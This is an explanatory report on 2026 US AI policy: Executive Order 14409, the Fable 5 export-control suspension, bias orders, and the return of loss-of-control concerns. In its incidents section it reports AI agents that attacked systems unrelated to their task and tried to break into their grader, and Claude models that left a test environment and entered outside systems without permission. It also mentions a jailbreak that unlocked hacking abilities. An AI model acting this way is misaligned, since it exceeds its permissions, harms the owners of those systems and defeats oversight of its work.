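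CAISI gained access to more American models in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But in June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

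### Claude Mythos and Executive Order 14409

That order grew out of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic judged the model so good at hacking that it released it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own software. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed with Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, how Mythos had changed the administration's attitude to AI risk. Mythos suited the national security argument well because an American company already had the hacking ability and the security agencies wanted it for themselves.

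Officials drafted an order on early access to such models. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Trump put off a signing in May and signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with the period cut to 30 days. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, within 60 days.
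2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can find and fix flaws early.

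The period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump also specified that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The 2026 order relies on a model's measured ability instead of its training compute, which answers the main objection to Biden's thresholds. But a model has to be tested before the threshold can apply, and developers are not required to request a test. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials have set the threshold sensibly, because it is classified.

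### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a limited group. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality.

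The two sides described the cause differently. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak that gave users of Fable 5 the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. They also said Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. A source close to Anthropic said officials had asked it, without giving details, to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

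Officials had good reason to act quickly if they were right, but if Anthropic was right, the same standard would remove almost every frontier model from the market. Outsiders had little basis for judging between them because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed out, the government had not published the directive.

In late June the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it remained unclear what technical or policy changes were behind the decision.

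The episode showed the limits of Trump's promise of no licensing, which applied only to one section of his order and left older powers, such as export controls, untouched. Cooperation had not protected Anthropic either. The company says it spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch. FOX Business's sources called the release the first test case for the new order, although the voluntary framework was not due until August.

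On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released them broadly only after the government gave its approval on 8 July. The progressive Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this system was "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the political right, reached much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

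Developers that watched Anthropic lose its main product for 18 days cannot treat an official request as optional, although two cases in one month do not prove that Washington has a permanent licensing system. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and Anthropic says that officials should be able to block unsafe releases. Both want Congress to write the rules, with a fair process that companies can see in advance. Such a law would have stricter formal requirements than Executive Order 14409 but would be more predictable for developers.

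### The framework since August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not describe the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies the next day, and only participants were to receive the details. Trump's order classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House was not obliged to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified.

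The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train models to score below the threshold and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA. Those reasons do not apply to the procedures for submitting a model or choosing trusted partners. Trusted partners get a commercial advantage as well as a chance to fix their software, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

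The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it would stop companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to the British institute, which also tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse, launched by the White House as Gold Eagle, where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws. A source told CNBC that the programme would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."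 His objection has some force, since the United States cannot review a Chinese company's model before the company publishes it. But whoever releases the next model, a few weeks' warning can help a bank or hospital repair its systems.

Control of testing moved closer to the president in the autumn. In September Trump told agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI became CAISSI. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior testing officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science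 adviser and his national cyber director. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence.

### Criticisms and replies

The order's only criterion is cyber ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus, or automate much of AI research, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Defenders of the order can reply that the strongest general models tend to be good at many things, so a cyber test will catch most of them, and that CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks. But a specialised biological model could escape both the cyber test and CAISI's testing. Trump's order has no equivalent to the separate, much lower compute threshold that Biden's order set for such models.

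The 30 days count back from a planned release, so the review may never begin for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. This gap particularly affects automated research. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants developers to disclose any system above the benchmark's level, whatever its stage of development. Its proposal would bring back part of the reporting duty that Trump revoked in 2025.

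The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short. The administration answered in general terms, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that government should partner with innovators and that Biden's approach had been "top-down". After June, outright refusal looks unlikely, at least among the leading American companies, probably more because of the threat of export controls than because of partnership.

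More time might not have helped in Fable's case. Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch, but other companies reported a way around them within days. If that jailbreak was serious, more outsiders should test models early, which the trusted-partner step could allow.

The Research Service also described an apparent shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack. The language and the agencies in charge did change, but the substance changed less than this description suggests. Biden's rules for frontier models were already mostly about weapons and hacking, which officials now call security issues.

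Some concern about control also survived in the government's rules for its own use of AI. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos, according to Defense One (2026), even as the Pentagon fought Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use. Under the memorandum, the systems these agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Developers have no matching federal duty for the models they sell to everyone else.

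## Arguments that lost federal support, and the return of loss of control

Security arguments protected federal work on weapons and hacking, but not Biden's programmes against discrimination and disinformation, most of which Trump's officials ended within six months. Loss of control also almost disappeared from federal policy, but it returned in the summer of 2026 after AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

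### How the meaning of bias changed

In 2023 Biden told the Justice Department to coordinate civil rights enforcement against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that unfairly disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or disability. He also asked for guidance on how federal contractors use AI in hiring and on the use of AI to screen tenants. He required the Commerce Department to study ways to label AI-generated images and trace their origin.

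Those instructions lapsed when Trump revoked the order, and his administration then withdrew related work:

- On his first day, Trump signed a separate order accusing the previous government of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on the subject.
- The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website in January.
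- In March, NIST rewrote its agreement with outside researchers working with the AI Safety Institute. It dropped fairness and the labelling of synthetic content, and added the reduction of "ideological bias".
- In April, the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI. Agencies must still test systems that affect people's rights and keep a human in charge, but they no longer have a specific duty to look for algorithmic discrimination.
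- Later that month, Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which rest on unequal results and need no proof of intent.

The change on disparate impact matters for AI because a hiring tool can learn to favor men from old hiring records without anyone at the company intending it. If the tool accepts 30% of male applicants and 18% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths (0.8) that federal regulators have used as a warning sign since 1978. But a regulator who has to prove intent will often have no case.

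On 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order lets agencies buy a large language model only if it is "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of an ideology that distorts models. Biden's policy had treated a system as biased if it put a protected group at an unfair disadvantage, even by accident, and had called for correcting it, but under Trump's order a developer's correction can itself count as bias.

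Officials could point to Google's image generator, which in 2024 produced racially diverse Vikings and American founders, leading Google to apologise and pause the feature. The administration argued that taxpayers should not fund models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, and that the order left private customers free to buy what they liked. Critics answered that singling out one side's views as bias is itself an ideological judgement. They also feared that federal contracts would influence what models tell everyone, since developers rarely train a separate model for the government.

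The administration's complaint is fair where the facts are clear, as with the founders' portraits. It is much weaker on contested political questions, where an official has to decide which answer counts as neutral. The order also doesn't help the rejected applicants in the hiring example, because a tool with no diversity policy can still turn away qualified women.

One social harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, kept support from both parties. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Supporters could point to identifiable victims, many of them teenagers, and did not have to settle what counts as disinformation.

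### Loss of control as a research topic

Biden's definition of a dangerous model included the ability to evade human control. The Action Plan reduced the subject to a short passage on research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model and why it produces a given answer), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness (making sure a system works properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). It proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

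Officials conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, but they worried mainly that this would make models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is a buyer's concern about reliability, and it supports research but not limits on developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, mentions interpretability only in the last sentence of its summary, in a list of research and security priorities.

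People who wanted more than research were dismissed as "doomers", meaning people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the doomers had been wrong, because the leading models were close in capability and none had improved itself fast enough to leave the others behind. By September 2026 he was describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

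The other accusation was regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Some suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot. But the California safety law that Anthropic had supported put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company's motives are also weak evidence of whether its warning is true.

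Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking burdensome rules, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, later criticised the company for circulating a weak draft law in Congress. He judged the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. If Hashim is right, the company's interests pulled it towards weak rules.

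### The incidents and the call to slow down

The most serious incident of the summer involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Other developers had similar, less severe problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

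In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay on 12 September. His case for slowing down has four premises:

1. Developers cannot yet reliably stop agents from pursuing a task by harmful means.
2. A more capable group of agents with the same fault could do catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.
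3. Abilities are growing faster than safeguards, because models now help to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.
4. Extra time would be useful. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter, but he considers today's models a rich source of evidence.

The incidents are good evidence for the first premise, since they happened at several companies and no attacker was directing the models. The botnet is a forecast. The agents in the Hugging Face case behaved wrongly but lacked the ability to cause a disaster, and how quickly agents will gain that ability is the hardest part of the argument for outsiders to check.

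Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and would also admit evaluators, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also agreed and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition to the US government.

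### Trump's answer and the split among officials

Trump replied the next day, during a visit to Ireland, that "negative" forces were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 14 September he called the warnings a hoax and part of a "SICK conspiracy" on social media, as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over".

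Some of Trump's officials were less dismissive than he was, while others were more combative. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. The following week, a memo circulated in the White House that tied Amodei to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close links to AI safety research, and blamed the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that a political adviser from outside the White House had written the memo. They also reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had joined the calls to slow down, which made the warnings harder to dismiss as one company's ideology.

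### Can laboratories slow themselves?

Sacks told the laboratories that if they thought the frontier was moving too fast, they could slow down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also said they did not need Congress to slow down. He opposed an emergency moratorium and warned against rushing into rules that lawmakers did not understand, but he said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

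One company's restraint may achieve very little. If four companies are each six months away from a dangerous capability and one decides to take 18 months instead, the capability still arrives in six months, and the cautious company has less money and influence when it does. All four might prefer a general slowdown to a race, yet each has reason to race if it expects the others to.

Sacks could answer that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all called for a slower pace, so they could agree on one themselves. But an agreement between competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could provide some of that support through an antitrust exemption. This would be a much smaller step than the regulation Sacks opposed, but it would not force any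 company to join an agreement.

Sacks is right that companies can do some things alone. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with evaluators by November. Evaluators can check what a company does, but they do not slow it down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

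The most difficult objection concerns China. Trump argued that any slowdown would waste the American lead. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But if Chinese developers are seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated in January, and only American companies take an extra year to reach some ability, China would reach it five months before they do. Amodei proposed negotiating with China while keeping tight controls on chip exports. His plan needs export controls that Trump had loosened in January, and the two governments had not agreed on a way to verify China's promises, which it also needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again rejected a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

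### The accord of 29 September

Trump brought the two camps together at the White House on 29 September. He signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed on four layers of controls and auditing:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
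2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The passage on unintended hacking put loss of control back into a White House document, two weeks after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. It gave the government no new powers. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", and Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were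 "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Banks use a similar arrangement of internal controls, auditors and board committees, but the law requires much of it and government examiners can punish a bank that neglects it. The accord had no such enforcement and, at first, no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration's Super Intelligence Force agreed on deadlines in early December. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company also writes its own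 internal standards, so six companies could all pass their audits with different levels of protection.

On the same day as the accord, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order that made "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI. According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), agencies must shorten the term to "SI". Trump also asked Congress to put it into law. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, the kind of system that worries Amodei. In federal documents the term now also covers ordinary software such as a mail-sorting program, so officials who want to discuss the special risks of superhuman systems will need another word for them.

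### The bills in Congress

By September, lawmakers had many proposals but little agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The Republican Senate leader, John Thune, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

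Republican Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. He said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" through independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

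By early December Congress had three more forceful proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act from the Democrat Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and one Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explained that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The differences are considerable:

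| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Catastrophic risk, in the words of the July version | Release of a dangerous advanced model | Unintended actions by models, and AI development that outruns human oversight |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Government's power | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Must approve an advanced model before its release | Sets binding standards, can block release and can limit how fast abilities grow |
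| Republican support | None formally; Trahan is still talking to Obernolte | None | One cosponsor, Celeste Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act draft deals most directly with loss of control. It would make developers liable if their models took unintended actions against other people, and it would have evaluators test models before companies used them even internally, a requirement absent from Trump's June cyber order. CAISI could also demand "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. But to limit how fast AI abilities grow, officials would need a reliable way to measure them. Biden's officials faced the same problem in 2023 and settled for counting computing operations.

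Schiff's approach is closer to what the administration already does. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current system of unofficial approvals.

The timing of the SAFE AI Act draft may be a bigger obstacle than its text. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in mid-2028, long after the period in which Amodei fears a catastrophic botnet.

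None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Only one Republican has put their name to the strongest draft.
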